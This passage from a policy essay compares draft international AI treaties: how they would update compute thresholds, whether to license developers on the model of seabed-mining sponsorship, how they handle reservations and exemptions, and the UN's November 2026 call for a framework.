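Treaties need a quick way to change compute thresholds because algorithms improve quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after four years a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using about 1.2 × 10²⁴, or 1/81 as many. A threshold that takes a year to change would lag behind the technology by a factor of three.

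With the time limit on objections, Halvia, the invented state with 60% of frontier development, could object to every annual reduction but would stay only one reduction behind the other parties. States that dislike majority voting would find this easier to accept than the Montreal Protocol's binding adjustments. Halvia could still withdraw, so the treaty would also need a long notice period.

Scher and colleagues would give this power to far fewer decision-makers. The head of the agreement's technical body could change a training threshold immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless an Executive Council, initially only the United States and China, approved it. The council could also amend the main text by consensus. The other parties could recommend amendments but would have no right to vote or object.

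The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two MIRI researchers, hosts *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. An earlier version had a council of 15 states, ten of them elected, and an annual conference with one vote for each party. The later design allows faster decisions and gives the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, a reason to join. But France or India would have to accept in advance any rule on which those two agreed. A departing state would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

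### Sponsorship under the law of the sea

The law of the sea convention reaches private seabed mining companies by requiring each one to be sponsored by a party to the convention. The seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) explained the system in *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011). The convention binds only states, and sponsorship makes its rules effective for companies, which exist under domestic law. A state must choose to sponsor a company and has no obligation to do so, even if the company is its national. If another state or its nationals effectively control the company, the company also needs that state's sponsorship.

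The sponsoring state has a "responsibility to ensure" that the company follows the rules. The chamber held that this is a duty of due diligence, not a guarantee that the company will comply. The state must adopt suitable laws, enforce them with some vigilance and do its utmost to obtain compliance. If it has taken reasonably appropriate measures, it is not liable for damage when the company breaks the rules anyway.

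The standard is stricter for riskier activities and may rise as scientific knowledge improves. A sponsor must also act on plausible signs of danger before the science is certain.

A licence to train frontier models could follow this pattern:

> No Party shall allow the training of a covered model on its territory unless a Party has licensed the developer and supervises it with due diligence. If another Party or its nationals control the developer, that Party must also license it.

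Google DeepMind, a London company with an American parent, would need British and American licences. A Texan subsidiary of Mistral would need both an American and a French licence, so Mistral could not escape its home regulator by moving the work. A duty of due diligence also suits AI better than a fixed list of tests, because a government that kept using old testing methods as better ones emerged would fall short of its duty, even if the parties had not amended the treaty.

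Seabed mining is an imperfect model for AI licensing. The international seabed belongs to no state, and a company has no right to its minerals until the Seabed Authority grants one. An AI developer already owns or rents its chips and works on a state's territory, so a licensing requirement would take away a freedom it now has. The Seabed Authority also reviews each mining contract itself. If an AI treaty relied on national licences alone, a lenient government could approve whatever its companies proposed. To prevent this, an international body would have to review the licences, and the United States and China would be reluctant to give it that power over their leading companies.

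The rule on control also needs careful drafting. The Seabed Authority did not require Canada to sponsor The Metals Company's subsidiaries alongside Nauru and Tonga. An AI treaty would have to define control by who owns the developer and directs its research. Otherwise, a company could get its only licence from a small state with few inspectors. Holding every sponsor to the same standard, as the chamber did, would not be enough, because few governments today could test a frontier model competently.

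Negotiators would also have to decide which stages of work need a licence. Under the law of the sea, prospecting requires no sponsor, and processing ore on land falls outside the system. But the Seabed Disputes Chamber included removing water from the ore at sea, because excluding it would have exempted some of the work most hazardous to the environment. The AI equivalent would be the further training and internal use that follow a model's main training run, and a licence that ended with that run would miss some of the riskiest activity.

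Sponsorship does not cover a developer in a state that has not joined the treaty, which is how The Metals Company came to apply for an American permit. AI regulators have one advantage, because developers depend on chip makers and cloud companies that could ask to see their licences. Trager and others proposed this check in 2023. As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, firms would need a licence to train models above a certain threshold, and providers of computing power could refuse to serve firms without one. With that check, the licensing model could work well among parties that control the supply of chips. If the United States did not join, it would mainly regulate European companies.

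### How published proposals treat options and companies

The same 2023 proposal by Trager and others would certify states instead of companies. An international organisation would judge whether each state's regulation met common standards. To be certified, a state would also have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. If the standards covered private firms, a state could not exempt its own and remain certified, so the proposal needs no separate clause on reservations. The proposal depends on large markets joining early, since losing trade with a few small countries would matter little to a major AI power.

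Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, with principles taken from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. Scholefield and colleagues report that its threshold would be 10²¹ operations and that the parties would meet at least once a year in Geneva to review it.

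Scholefield and colleagues propose their own conditional AI safety treaty. National AI safety institutes would set a computing threshold and audit every model above it during development. If they found an unacceptable risk in a model, "states parties should ensure its development is paused". The treaty would "ideally" apply to private and public developers, for civilian or military use, with no exception for an international research institute. This is the broadest coverage of any of the proposals, and it would not allow the Framework Convention's exemption for defence. However, the proposal only lists provisions and does not specify whether a state could make a reservation to any of them. The seabed chamber read "ensure" as a duty of due diligence, so a state whose developer secretly continued training might not be in breach.

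The MIRI draft is the most detailed, with fifteen articles, but none is devoted to reservations or entry into force. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state could therefore make any reservation compatible with the agreement's object and purpose. A reservation exempting private developers would surely fail that test. One that limited inspections of military data centres might pass, especially since the draft already allows more limited physical access to sensitive sites. By default, the Convention also requires every negotiating state to consent before a treaty enters into force, so a single government could block the agreement. Negotiators would presumably fill both gaps.

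The MIRI draft lets its technical body grant exemptions for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, instead of letting states opt out. Either the United States or China can veto an exemption. The Montreal Protocol's exemptions for essential uses likewise require a collective decision. The draft's measures against outsiders are far harsher than those in any environmental treaty. A party could take "Protective Actions", including sabotage and military strikes as a last resort, against any state that tried to build superintelligence, whether or not that state had joined. Few governments would sign such a clause, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

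Governments could instead develop the most advanced AI together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a plain-English draft treaty for such a project. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most tasks. States that built AI themselves would need no sponsor because the treaty would bind them directly, as the Law of the Sea Convention does with states that mine the seabed themselves. But private developers would compete with the project, so its members would still need a rule on what companies may train.

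### The United Nations call of November 2026

The most recent official initiative has no clauses yet. On 23 November 2026, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

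The next day Guterres told the Security Council that accountability must reach the companies that build AI systems, and compared them with the makers of aircraft and medicines. In the same speech, reported in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he asked for a "legally binding instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons but used the looser word "framework" for AI risks in general. Voluntary standards could satisfy that second request without requiring any state to bind its companies.

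The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action urges governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also asked for support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control. Poorer states may join a treaty mainly for access to computing power, as China and India joined the Montreal Protocol mainly for finance.

The Council of Europe took more than two years to get from its zero draft to a text open for signature, and it did so by leaving the question of private companies to each party. UN negotiators with a one-year deadline would face even more pressure to do the same. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) describes the framework Guterres wants as "globally inclusive", which also suggests a loose text.

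### The case for a looser treaty

A loose treaty may be better than a strict one. A strict treaty that only the EU and a few small states joined would cover Mistral in its home country, but American companies only through what they sell in Europe. A loose treaty that included the United States and China would cover the other ten leading developers and about 90% of the computing power in the 2025 figures. Even if it only required governments to report large training runs and serious incidents, other states would learn more about the most dangerous work than they would under the strict treaty.

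Early rules may also become outdated. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed in 2025 set their thresholds for regulation anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. The proposals drew on much the same evidence, so the spread reflects how little anyone knew about which models are dangerous. A fixed threshold misses dangerous models as training becomes more efficient, and it burdens harmless ones as computing gets cheaper and ordinary companies train larger models. A treaty containing tests written for the chatbots of 2023 would barely have addressed agents that break into other organisations' computers.

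Some researchers doubt that a treaty is feasible soon. Scholefield and colleagues cite scholars who would instead strengthen the existing mix of summits, standards bodies and voluntary codes, because they see rivalry between the major powers and slow ratification as obstacles to a binding agreement.

The argument that treaties become outdated applies most strongly to numbers and test methods, which can go in an annex that the parties revise every year. It applies much less to the clauses on who is bound, because a rule that private developers are covered, or that an exemption expires, does not become obsolete when algorithms improve.

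The argument about participation is harder to answer because much depends on whether a loose treaty would tighten later. Villalobos and Maas, whose work Scholefield and colleagues summarise, propose a broad framework convention that lists its future protocols and sets timetables for negotiating them. Scher and colleagues describe a staged path in which the United States and China would begin with a joint declaration on responsible AI, then notify each other of large training runs, and accept binding limits only after they had tried out ways to verify them. The Framework Convention has no such timetable, so governments that join have little reason to reopen its terms.

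If keeping the United States and China in the treaty required concessions, the best one would be to drop the limits on non-parties, which would matter much less with both countries in the treaty. Negotiators could also accept a longer opt-out for private developers. The expiry date and the duty to publish reasons would be the worst things to give up, because without them a state that joined on loose terms could keep those terms for good.
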